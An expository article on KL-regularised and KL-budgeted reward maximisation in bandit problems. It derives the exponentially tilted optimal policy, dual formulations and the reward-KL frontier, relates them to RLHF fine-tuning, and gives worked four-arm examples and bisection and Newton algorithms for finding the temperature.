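# Maximising reward under a KL budget from a reference policy in bandit problems

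## Maximising reward while staying close to a reference policy

Many decision problems start with a numerical score for each possible action and a way of acting that already works fairly well, such as a news website's usual mix of headlines or a language model's usual way of answering. The goal is to raise the score without abandoning the existing behaviour. A common way to do this is to maximise the expected score while limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new behaviour and the old, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. Reinforcement learning algorithms use such limits to keep each update small, and developers use them when fine-tuning language models on human preferences, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

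### Policies, rewards and bandits

A policy π is a probability distribution over actions, and π(a) is the probability of taking action a. Each action carries a reward r(a), a number that is larger for better outcomes. If the reward varies from one occasion to the next, r(a) stands for its mean. The expected reward of a policy is the average of the rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities:

E_π[r] = Σ_a π(a) r(a)

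In a bandit problem, the decision-maker takes one action and receives one reward, and the action doesn't affect later situations. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the name to a gambler facing several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out differently. This is why actions are often called "arms". His examples include a website that picks a headline for each visitor, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

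In a contextual bandit, the learner observes a context x before choosing an action a. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the examples of an advertising system that sees which page a user is reading and a doctor who sees a patient's characteristics before picking a treatment. The action affects the reward but not which context comes next. A policy is a distribution π(a|x) over actions for each context x, and the plain bandit is the special case in which the context never changes.

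The optimisation problem takes the rewards as given, whereas most of the bandit literature is about learning unknown rewards by trying arms. With known rewards and no other constraint, the best policy would always take the arm with the highest reward. Under a limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, the best policy is generally random, and it reweights the reference policy's probabilities by an exponential function of the reward.

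### A whole response as one action

A language model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, so a response looks like a long series of decisions. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) explain in *RL in Name Only?* why the usual training set-up still reduces to a contextual bandit. The state at each step is just the prompt plus the tokens so far, choosing a token appends it to the text with no outside randomness, and the reward arrives only when the response is complete. The prompt can therefore serve as the context and the complete response as a single arm. Samineni and colleagues intend this as a criticism, because they argue that under these assumptions a popular training method does little more than supervised learning on filtered samples. Other authors adopt the same reduction for convenience, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from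 Human Feedback* that many RLHF methods do so.

The reduction requires that the response not affect the next prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this holds in standard RLHF because the prompts come from a fixed dataset. In a conversation over several turns, each response can affect the next prompt, so a formulation with a longer horizon may fit better. The reward can come from a model trained on human comparisons or from an automatic check. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) treats the automatic case as a bandit whose arms give a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

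The drawback of the simplification is that the number of arms grows exponentially with the length of the response, as *REBEL* (2024) observes. For example, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to write continuations 24 tokens long, which makes about 10^113 possible arms for each prompt. The mathematics is the same as for four arms, but the policy is too large to write out as a table.

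### KL divergence

Write π_ref for the reference policy, the fixed distribution from which departure is measured. The KL divergence of a new policy π from it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

The logarithm is positive for actions the new policy takes more often than the reference does and negative for actions it takes less often. The divergence is the average of these logarithms under the new policy. It is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

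Suppose the reference takes action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, and a new policy takes each with probability 0.5. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats

The whole cost comes from B, which the new policy takes five times as often as before; the term for A is negative and offsets part of it. Swapping the two policies gives

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

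KL divergence can differ depending on which policy comes first, so it is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one. Lambert calls the direction with the new policy first the "reverse" KL and explains that the penalty is large when the new policy puts substantial probability where the reference put little.

If the reference never takes B and the new policy takes it even once in a thousand times, the KL divergence is infinite because the sum contains a division by zero. Dropping an action uses much less of the budget. If the reference takes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, a policy that always takes B has a divergence of ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 nats, and one that always takes A has a divergence of only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11. A finite limit on the divergence in this direction therefore rules out actions the reference never takes, but it does not require the new policy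 to keep every action the reference does take.

A language model has too many possible responses to compute the KL divergence exactly, but the developer can estimate it by sampling responses from the new model. For each response, the developer subtracts the log-probability under the reference model from the log-probability under the new model, then averages the results. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence also adds up token by token.

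### A budget or a price

One way to state the problem sets a KL budget ε:

maximise E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε

Another charges for departure at a fixed rate β, called the temperature:

maximise E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The second expression is the KL-regularised objective. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) sets out both forms for prompts and responses. Its budget applies to the KL divergence averaged over prompts, so a policy may move far from the reference on some prompts if it stays close on others.

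The penalised and budgeted problems share their solutions, and *Advanced Policies* (2020) proves one direction in a few lines. Let π_β be the policy that maximises the penalised objective, and let δ be its KL divergence from the reference. Any other policy with divergence at most δ has a penalty no larger than that of π_β. Its penalised score is also no higher, so its expected reward cannot be higher. Hence π_β also maximises expected reward under a budget of δ.

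Conversely, a suitable KL penalty weight exists for every budget that restricts the choice of policy. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves this for a related fine-tuning problem, in which the limit applies to the mix of perspectives in a model's answers. In both problems, the best policy uses the whole budget if the budget is greater than zero and smaller than the divergence of the policy that would be optimal without a limit. A budget of zero allows only the reference policy, and a budget at least as large as that divergence has no effect.

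The choice between ε and β still matters in practice because the budget ε is in nats, while the temperature β is in units of reward per nat. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy for a given ε unchanged, but it moves the best policy for a given β much further from the reference, exactly as dividing β by 10 would. Conversely, as Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) remark in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, rescaling the rewards can eliminate the temperature. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy in either problem.

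A fixed β also does not determine the eventual divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β and different random seeds sometimes reached quite different divergences, which made the models hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when it was below. One target was 8 nats for a 24-token continuation, or a third of a nat per token on average.

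A budget has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how much reward the last nat adds. If two arms have expected rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, the constrained problem still moves probability to the better one until the budget runs out, for a gain of at most 0.01. With any substantial β, the penalised policy would barely move. So ε suits someone who knows how much drift is tolerable, and β suits someone who knows how much extra reward would justify each nat of drift. The penalty is also easier to build into training, since the developer only has to subtract β ln(π/π_ref) from the reward of each sampled response. This may be why people speak of a "KL budget", as Lambert does, even when the quantity they set is β.

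### Reasons for a limit

The most familiar reason for staying close to the reference policy is that the reward may be wrong. A reward model learned from human judgments is an estimate, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard warning that a policy trained only to maximise it may exploit its errors. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy where their reward model was valid, which was roughly on the kind of text the model had been trained on. It is harder to say how much a KL limit protects against errors in the reward.

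A limit can be useful even when the reward is accurate, because the reference may have strengths that the reward doesn't measure. The reference policy in RLHF is usually a model already fine-tuned on good demonstrations, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as carrying fluency, the ability to follow instructions and a prior over reasonable responses. Ziegler and colleagues deliberately asked people to judge only the style of a text and relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic. Lambert reports related evidence from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who studied how much models forget earlier tasks when trained on a new one. Forgetting closely tracked the divergence between the original and trained models, with an R² of 0.96. However, they measured the divergence with the original model as the first argument, so the result does not carry over directly to a budget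 on KL(π‖π_ref).

The remaining reason applies to algorithms that improve a policy over many rounds. They learn from data gathered under the current policy, which can reveal little about policies far from it. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) states the bandit version as raising the expected return while penalising the change from the old policy to the new. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) describes two widely used algorithms, Trust Region Policy Optimization and Proximal Policy Optimization, in similar terms. Here the reference is the latest policy and moves with every update, whereas the RLHF penalty usually refers to a fixed starting model. A training run can have both kinds of limit, and they may overlap. Samineni and colleagues leave the penalty out of their analysis, citing studies in which it had little effect on performance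 once clipping already kept each update small.

### A four-arm example

A small bandit with known rewards makes the trade-off concrete. The budget is ε = 0.5 nats.

| Arm | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 |

The reference policy takes the worst arm half the time and the best arm one time in twenty. Its expected reward is 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.32. Always taking arm 4 would raise this to 1, but the KL divergence from the reference policy would be −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 nats, six times the budget.

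Between these extremes there are many ways to spend half a nat, and they are not equally good. Here are a few policies picked by hand:

| Policy (probabilities of arms 1 to 4) | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.32 | 0 |
| More of arm 4, the rest in proportion (0.329, 0.197, 0.099, 0.375) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| More of arms 3 and 4 (0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.20) | 0.63 | 0.39 |
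| No arm 1, the rest in proportion (0, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Always arm 4 (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Putting all the extra probability on arm 4, the best arm, uses nearly the whole KL budget but earns less than the policy that favours arms 3 and 4 together, which has a smaller KL divergence. Arm 4 is rare under the reference, so raising its probability to 0.375 multiplies it by 7.5, and the logarithm of that ratio adds a lot to the divergence. Arm 3 has almost as high a reward and starts with three times the probability. Removing arm 1 earns slightly more than either policy but exceeds the budget.

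The penalised objective gives each of these policies a single score. At β = 0.3, always taking arm 4 scores 1 − 0.3 × 3.0 = 0.10, below the reference's 0.32, while the policy that favours arms 3 and 4 scores 0.63 − 0.3 × 0.39 ≈ 0.51. That policy's KL is about 0.1 nats below the budget, so another policy within the budget has a higher expected reward.

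## Why the best policy reweights the reference exponentially

The policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective multiplies each reference probability by an exponential function of the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

π_η(a) = π_ref(a) exp(η r(a)) / Σ_b π_ref(b) exp(η r(b))

Here η = 1/β is the inverse temperature, and π_η is the tilted policy. The logarithm of the denominator is the log-partition function:

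A(η) = ln Σ_b π_ref(b) exp(η r(b))

The tilted policy is therefore π_η(a) = π_ref(a) exp(η r(a) − A(η)).

Tilting multiplies the ratio between two arms' probabilities by the exponential of η times the difference in their rewards. In the four-arm example, the reference takes arm 4 a tenth as often as arm 1, and arm 4's reward is higher by 1. At η = 3, tilting multiplies that ratio by e³ ≈ 20, so the tilted policy takes arm 4 about twice as often as arm 1. Its probabilities for the four arms are (0.111, 0.299, 0.367, 0.223). Its expected reward is 0.666 at a divergence of 0.494 nats, higher than that of every hand-picked policy within the budget of 0.5.

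### Derivation with Lagrange multipliers

The probabilities must sum to one, so the Lagrangian has one multiplier λ for that condition:

L = Σ_a π(a) r(a) − β Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − λ (Σ_a π(a) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

r(a) − β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β − λ = 0

and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) exp(−1 − λ/β)

The last factor is the same for every arm, so it only rescales the probabilities. The exponential appears because r(a) − β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) must be equal across arms at the optimum. If it were higher for one arm than for another, moving a little probability from the second arm to the first would raise the objective. The logarithm of π/π_ref is therefore linear in the reward, so the ratio itself is exponential in the reward.

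This Lagrangian ignores the requirement that no probability be negative. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* explains why that is harmless. The derivative of x ln x tends to minus infinity as x approaches zero, so adding a small enough probability to an arm that has none always improves the objective. The best policy therefore never drops an arm that the reference takes.

### Completing the KL term

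A zero derivative does not by itself prove a maximum. One could appeal to the concavity of the objective, but Schulman and colleagues give a shorter argument that needs no calculus and resembles completing the square. Write out the divergence of an arbitrary policy π from the tilted policy:

KL(π‖π_η) = KL(π‖π_ref) − η E_π[r] + A(η)

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives the objective J(π):

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β A(η) − β KL(π‖π_η)

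The term β A(η) does not depend on π. The other term is never positive and is zero only when π = π_η. So the tilted policy π_η is the unique maximiser, and the maximum is β A(η).

The identity also gives the exact loss from using any other policy, which is β times that policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy. At β = 1/3, the maximum in the example is 0.5015, and the hand-picked policy that favours arms 3 and 4 scores 0.4989. Its divergence from the tilted policy is 0.0078 nats, and a third of that is 0.0026, the difference between the two scores.

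An arm gains probability exactly when its reward exceeds the objective's maximum, β A(η), because π_η(a)/π_ref(a) = exp((r(a) − β A(η))/β). Here the maximum is 0.5015. Arm 2's reward of 0.5 is just below that, so its probability falls from 0.300 to 0.299. Arm 1 also loses probability, while arms 3 and 4 gain it. Schulman and colleagues call r(a) − β A(η) the advantage.

A neural network usually cannot represent the tilted policy exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the identity still applies. Within any restricted class of policies, the policy with the highest J also has the smallest KL(π‖π_η), so training on the regularised objective means fitting the tilted policy as closely as the class allows.

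Neither derivation depends on the number of arms, so the formula also covers whole responses from a language model. The sum in the denominator then has far too many terms to compute directly, though it simplifies in special cases. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference that draws each token independently and a reward that adds up over tokens. The tilted policy also draws each token independently, with the same η for every token. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) lets each token depend on the one before it. Tilting multiplies each transition probability by the exponential of η times that transition's reward, and repeated matrix multiplication gives the normalising sum.

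### The budgeted problem and its dual

The same identity solves the problem with a budget. For any policy π and any β > 0,

E_π[r] = β A(1/β) + β KL(π‖π_ref) − β KL(π‖π_{1/β})

If π is within the budget, the middle term is at most βε, and the last term is never positive. Hence every policy within the budget satisfies

E_π[r] ≤ βε + β ln E_ref[exp(r/β)]

where E_ref is the average under the reference policy. Every temperature gives a valid ceiling on the reward, and the dual problem is to find the lowest one:

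minimise βε + β ln E_ref[exp(r/β)] over β ≥ 0

At β = 0, the second term is defined by its limit, the highest reward among the arms to which the reference gives positive probability. With ε = 0.5, the ceiling in the example is 1 at β = 0, 0.697 at β = 0.2, 0.668 at β = 1/3, 0.694 at β = 0.5 and 0.881 at β = 1. The dual has only one unknown, β, however many arms there are.

There is a duality gap if the lowest ceiling is above the best attainable reward. Suppose some temperature makes the tilted policy's divergence exactly ε. Then the policy's middle term equals βε and its last term is zero, so its reward reaches the ceiling. The tilted policy is therefore optimal and the gap is zero. It is also the only optimum, since any other policy within the budget has a positive last term and so a lower reward. Yang and colleagues reach the same result from the general optimality conditions for convex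 problems. In the example, a numerical search gives a temperature of about 0.331 (η ≈ 3.02). The best policy is (0.109, 0.298, 0.368, 0.225), with a reward of 0.668.

The gap is also zero for a more general reason. Expected reward is linear in the policy and KL divergence is convex, so the problem is convex. The reference policy has zero divergence from itself, so it strictly satisfies the constraint for any positive budget. Convex problems with a strictly feasible point normally have no gap. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove this for discrete and continuous distributions, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend it to a wide class of divergences.

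When the KL budget is zero, no policy can satisfy the constraint strictly, but the primal and dual optimal values are still equal. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) treats this case separately, noting that only the reference is feasible and that β ln E_ref[exp(r/β)] falls towards the reference's expected reward as β grows without limit. The dual objective approaches its infimum but does not reach it at any finite β.

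Yang and colleagues also bound how far a nearly optimal policy can be from the optimal one. If a policy within the budget earns δ less than the best, its divergence from the best policy is at most ηδ. The identity splits the shortfall into two parts:

δ = β (ε − KL(π‖π_ref)) + β KL(π‖π_η)

The first part of the shortfall comes from unused budget and the second from using budget on the wrong arms. The hand-picked policy that favours arms 3 and 4 falls short by 0.038, of which 0.035 comes from unused budget. The policy that puts all its extra probability on arm 4 uses nearly the whole budget and falls short by 0.116, almost all of it from misallocation.

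With several contexts, such as prompts, the solution depends on whether the budget limits each context's divergence or the average. Yang and colleagues limit the divergence for each prompt, so each prompt has its own temperature. Mroueh limits the average over prompts, so all prompts share one temperature. If two prompts had different temperatures β, moving some of the budget to the prompt with the higher β would raise the average reward. Further constraints change only the exponent. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (Yan, 2026) adds a limit on expected cost, which replaces the reward in the exponent with the reward minus a multiple of the cost.

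### How reward and divergence change with η

Solving for the temperature numerically requires knowing how the tilted policy responds to η. Differentiating the log-partition function gives the expected reward:

A′(η) = Σ_a π_ref(a) r(a) exp(η r(a)) / Σ_b π_ref(b) exp(η r(b)) = E_{π_η}[r]

Each arm's probability changes at rate π_η(a)(r(a) − E_{π_η}[r]), so arms with above-average rewards gain and the others lose. Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives the variance of the reward under the tilted policy:

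d E_{π_η}[r] / dη = A″(η) = Var_{π_η}(r)

The divergence follows from the definition of the tilted policy, since ln(π_η/π_ref) = η r − A(η):

KL(π_η‖π_ref) = η A′(η) − A(η)

In its derivative, two terms cancel:

d KL(π_η‖π_ref) / dη = A′(η) + η A″(η) − A′(η) = η Var_{π_η}(r)

Both *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) use this calculation to show that the divergence never falls as η rises from zero. It rises strictly unless all arms with positive probability under the reference policy have the same reward. Therefore, at most one temperature can make the divergence equal a given budget.

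The slope of the dual objective with respect to β is ε − KL(π_η‖π_ref). It is zero when the tilted policy uses the whole budget, negative when β is too low, and positive when β is too high. The dual is convex in β, so minimising it finds the temperature that meets the budget.

The table follows the tilted policy in the example from the reference to the best arm.

| η | β | Tilted policy | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Variance of reward |
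|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | (0.500, 0.300, 0.150, 0.050) | 0.320 | 0 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.341, 0.338, 0.228, 0.093) | 0.444 | 0.063 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.206, 0.336, 0.306, 0.152) | 0.565 | 0.243 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.333 | (0.111, 0.299, 0.367, 0.223) | 0.666 | 0.494 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0.2 | (0.025, 0.185, 0.414, 0.375) | 0.799 | 1.013 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.1 | (0.000, 0.028, 0.281, 0.691) | 0.930 | 1.922 | 0.014 |
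| ∞ | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.000 | 2.996 | 0 |

At η = 3, the variance is 0.089, so raising η by 0.1 adds about 0.009 to the reward and 0.027 nats to the divergence. As η increases, the variance first rises, because the reference concentrates on arm 1 and a little tilting spreads the probability more evenly. It then falls as the policy concentrates on the best arms.

### The reward-KL frontier

The reward-KL frontier is the curve of the highest expected reward at each budget, and the tilted policies trace it out. Its slope is the ratio of the two derivatives, in which the variance cancels:

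d(reward) / d(KL) = Var_{π_η}(r) / (η Var_{π_η}(r)) = 1/η = β

The temperature β is therefore the marginal reward per nat. With a KL budget of half a nat, β is 0.331 at the optimum, so increasing the budget by 0.01 nats would increase the reward by about 0.0033. In the table, going from η = 2 to η = 3 adds an average of 0.40 reward per nat, while going from η = 5 to η = 10 adds only 0.14. Each average lies between the β values at the two ends of its interval.

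Since β falls as the budget grows, the frontier is concave, and each nat adds less reward than the one before. Mixing policies also shows this. Tossing a fair coin between two policies earns the average of their rewards, and because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence from the reference is at most the average of theirs. The frontier therefore cannot lie below a straight line between two of its points. It is vertical at a budget of zero, where β is infinite, and flattens to a slope of zero where it reaches the highest reward.

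Tilting also solves the reverse problem of reaching a given expected reward with the least divergence. If π earns the same expected reward as π_η, the identity becomes

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π_η‖π_ref) + KL(π‖π_η)

so any other policy with that reward costs more. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) refers to this as the minimum-discrimination-information principle and applies it to a continuous case. For a reference density that decays exponentially, the closest density on a fixed interval with a given mean is again exponential in form, and exactly one rate fits each mean strictly inside the interval.

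### Edge cases

If every arm that the reference takes has the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the tilted policy equals the reference at every η, so no temperature can use up a positive KL budget. The budgeted problem then has many solutions, because all policies that take only these arms have the same expected reward.

The constraint also stops binding when the budget is large. As η grows, the tilted policy converges to the reference restricted to the best arms and rescaled. If the reference gives those arms a total probability of p*, the divergence converges to −ln p*. Any budget at or above this value allows the highest reward, and the dual reaches its minimum at β = 0. In the example, this value is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 nats. If arm 3 also had a reward of 1, the value would be −ln 0.20 ≈ 1.6 nats. A larger budget would then allow many optimal mixtures of arms 3 and 4, and the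 tilted policies would converge to the one closest to the reference.

With finitely many options, the divergence of a tilted distribution cannot exceed −ln p*, so a suitable temperature exists only for budgets below that. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) wrongly describes this divergence as unbounded and concludes that a suitable temperature exists for every finite budget. Yan avoids this error by giving the exponential formula only when the dual attains its minimum at a positive temperature.

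Tilting multiplies each action's reference probability by a positive factor, so an action that the reference never takes keeps probability zero, however high its reward. Tilting can raise any positive probability, even a tiny one. If the reference takes an action one time in a million, always taking it would require a KL budget of 13.8 nats, and a smaller budget would still allow the policy to take it more often than the reference does.

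With infinitely many actions, rewards can be unbounded and the log-partition function may be infinite. Hu and Hong show that the optimal value is finite only if E_ref[exp(ηr)] is finite for some positive η. If no such η exists because very high rewards are too common under the reference, even a tiny budget allows an unlimited expected reward.

### Origins and robust optimisation

The exponential form is much older than reinforcement learning. In statistical mechanics, a system in contact with a heat bath occupies each state with probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), in suitable units. This distribution minimises the free energy, which is the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy. If the reward is minus the energy and the reference is uniform, the KL-regularised objective is minus the free energy, plus a constant. The Gibbs variational principle is the general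 result that A(1) is the maximum of E_π[r] − KL(π‖π_ref). Conversely, KL(π‖π_ref) is the largest value of E_π[f] − ln E_ref[exp(f)] over all bounded functions f, a result that Kuhn and colleagues credit to Donsker and Varadhan. Statisticians often credit exponential tilting to the actuary Fredrik Esscher, and it has long been used to estimate the probabilities of rare events.

Distributionally robust optimisation involves the opposite problem, minimising expected reward under a KL budget. A planner has an estimate of how uncertain quantities behave and wants a decision that still works well if the estimate is somewhat wrong. An imagined adversary picks the worst distribution for the planner within a given KL divergence of the estimate. This distribution tilts the estimate towards bad outcomes, with exp(−ηr) in place of exp(ηr). In the four-arm example, a budget of half a nat lets an adversary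 lower the expected reward from 0.32 to 0.03, while the decision-maker can use the same budget to raise it to 0.67.

Duality is especially useful here because the planner's problem nests one optimisation inside another. Hu and Hong replace the adversary's maximisation of expected loss with its dual, a minimisation over a single multiplier, so the planner can minimise over the decision and the multiplier together. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use the same dual at every step of a long decision problem, where the adversary chooses how the environment responds. They also cover the case where the budget reaches −ln p, where p is the smallest positive transition probability. The adversary can then force any possible transition, and only the worst path matters. Kuhn and colleagues note that the optimistic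 version, which picks the best distribution in the set, leads to upper confidence bound algorithms for bandits, which choose the arm with the highest plausible reward.

### Other divergences

KL belongs to the family of f-divergences, which have the form Σ_a π_ref(a) f(π(a)/π_ref(a)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Replacing KL with another member keeps the problem convex but changes the shape of the reweighting. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* derives the general solution, in which the inverse of the derivative of f takes the place of the exponential. For the Pearson χ² divergence, with f(x) = (x − 1)²/2, the reweighting is linear:

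π(a) = π_ref(a) (1 + (r(a) − E_ref[r])/β)

This holds as long as no probability comes out negative. In the example at β = 0.5, it gives (0.18, 0.41, 0.29, 0.12). The probability of arm 1 reaches zero at β = 0.32 and stays there at lower temperatures, which never happens with a KL penalty at a positive temperature. Most other choices of f require a numerical search even for the normalising constant. Some also fail to rule out actions that the reference never takes. Kuhn and colleagues show that this depends on how fast f grows for large ratios. KL and Pearson χ² give an infinite penalty to any policy that uses such actions, whereas total variation and the KL divergence with its arguments swapped give a finite one.

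## Finding the temperature by bisection

The best policy within a KL budget is a tilted policy, so finding it requires only the inverse temperature η at which the divergence equals ε. There is usually no formula for this η, but the divergence rises with η, so it can be found by bisection. The algorithm keeps one value of η whose divergence is within the budget and one whose divergence exceeds it, and repeatedly tests the midpoint.

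### The algorithm

```
function BEST_POLICY(π_ref, r, ε, tol):
    drop every arm with π_ref(a) = 0
    r_max, r_min ← highest and lowest remaining reward
    p* ← total reference probability of the arms with reward r_max
    if ε ≥ −ln p*:                        # the budget does not bind
        return π_ref restricted to those arms and rescaled

    lo ← 0
    hi ← 1 / (r_max − r_min)
    while KL(hi) ≤ ε:                     # double until over budget
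        lo ← hi
        hi ← 2 · hi

    while hi − lo > tol:                  # halve the interval
        mid ← (lo + hi) / 2
        if KL(mid) ≤ ε:  lo ← mid
        else:            hi ← mid

    return the tilted policy at η = lo    # the feasible end

function KL(η):
    z(a) ← ln π_ref(a) + η r(a)           for every arm a
    m ← max of z(a)
    A ← m + ln Σ_a exp(z(a) − m)
    π(a) ← exp(z(a) − A)                  for every arm a
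    return η Σ_a π(a) r(a) − A
```

The first test handles budgets large enough for the policy to choose only arms with the highest reward. It also handles the case where all arms have the same reward, because p* is then 1 and the function returns the reference policy. After this test, the rewards cannot all be equal, so computing the starting value of `hi` never divides by zero. Starting from the inverse of the reward range makes the search independent of the units of reward. The search uses η rather than β because the reference policy corresponds to η = 0 but to an infinite β.

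### Why the search succeeds

The divergence rises steadily from zero towards −ln p*, which is above ε if the first test has failed. It therefore crosses ε exactly once, and the doubling loop eventually passes that point. From then on, the divergence is within the budget at `lo` and above it at `hi`, so the crossing stays between them. Returning `lo` guarantees a policy within the budget, while the midpoint of the final interval might give one slightly over it.

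Each halving of the interval adds one binary digit of precision, so each decimal digit takes about 3.3 halvings. If the doubling loop ran at least once, it leaves an interval whose width equals its lower endpoint, and m halvings bring the relative error in η below 2^−m. Twenty halvings reduce it to about one part in a million. Each test of η requires one pass over the arms.

The loss from stopping early is also easy to bound. The expected reward grows with η at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, which is at most a quarter of the squared reward range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, stopping when the interval has width 10⁻⁶ lowers the expected reward by at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

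When ε is just below −ln p*, the required η is large, and rounding can still make the computed divergence level off before it passes ε. Practical code therefore caps the number of doublings. In the four-arm example, a budget of 2.9 nats, close to the maximum of 3.0, requires η ≈ 26.3.

### Preventing overflow

A direct calculation of exp(η r(a)) fails for large exponents. In standard double-precision arithmetic the exponential overflows once its argument passes about 709, so a score of 1,000 overflows even at η = 1. The function above avoids this with the log-sum-exp trick, which subtracts the largest exponent m before exponentiating and adds it back afterwards:

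ln Σ_a exp(z(a)) = m + ln Σ_a exp(z(a) − m)

Every exponent on the right is now zero or negative, and the largest term is exactly 1, so the sum can neither overflow nor vanish. Terms too small to represent become zero, with a negligible effect on the sum. Putting ln π_ref(a) inside the exponent also prevents tiny reference probabilities from rounding to zero before they are used. A long response from a language model can easily have a log-probability of −1,000, which is too small to represent as an ordinary probability.

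### The four-arm example solved

The budget of 0.5 nats is well below −ln p* ≈ 3.0, so it binds. The rewards range from 0 to 1, so the search starts at η = 1.

| η tested | KL (nats) | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | above 1 |
| 2 | 0.243 | above 2 |
| 4 | 0.761 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 0.494 | 3 to 4 |
| 3.5 | 0.628 | 3 to 3.5 |
| 3.25 | 0.561 | 3 to 3.25 |
| 3.125 | 0.527 | 3 to 3.125 |
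| 3.0625 | 0.511 | 3 to 3.0625 |
| 3.0313 | 0.502 | 3 to 3.0313 |
| 3.0156 | 0.498 | 3.0156 to 3.0313 |

Returning the lower end of the interval at this point would already give an expected reward within 0.001 of the best. Fourteen more halvings shrink the interval below 10⁻⁶ and give η ≈ 3.0226, or β ≈ 0.331. This is the optimum quoted earlier, with the policy (0.109, 0.298, 0.368, 0.225) and an expected reward of 0.668.

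### Newton's method

Newton's method uses the slope of the divergence as well as its value. The slope with respect to η is η times the variance of the reward, so the update is

η ← η + (ε − KL(π_η‖π_ref)) / (η Var_{π_η}(r))

In the example, the first step from η = 2 gives 3.1395, the second gives 3.0229 and the third gives 3.0226, which is correct to four decimal places. Bisection needs more than ten halvings for the same accuracy.

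Newton's method can fail from a bad starting point. At η = 0 the slope is zero, so the step is undefined. At η = 10 the policy puts nearly all its probability on the best arms, so the variance is only 0.014 and the step is so large that it lands at η ≈ −0.48, where the policy favours bad arms. When η is small, the divergence is about η²/2 times the variance under the reference. Setting this equal to ε gives a good starting point, η ≈ √(2ε/Var), which is 2.90 in the example. The standard safeguard is to keep the bisection interval and halve it whenever a Newton step would land outside it. The computation saved hardly matters for a handful of arms, but it can be worthwhile when each evaluation sums over millions.

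### Gradient descent on the dual

The slope of the dual objective in β is ε minus the divergence, so gradient descent with step size α is

β ← β − α (ε − KL(π_{1/β}‖π_ref))

The temperature rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under, much as in the controllers that adjust β during fine-tuning. This is the slowest of the three methods on a fixed problem. Near the solution of the example, a step size of 0.1 removes about a quarter of the error at each step, so each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes about eight steps. The iteration diverges if the step size is above 0.82. These numbers change if the rewards are rescaled.

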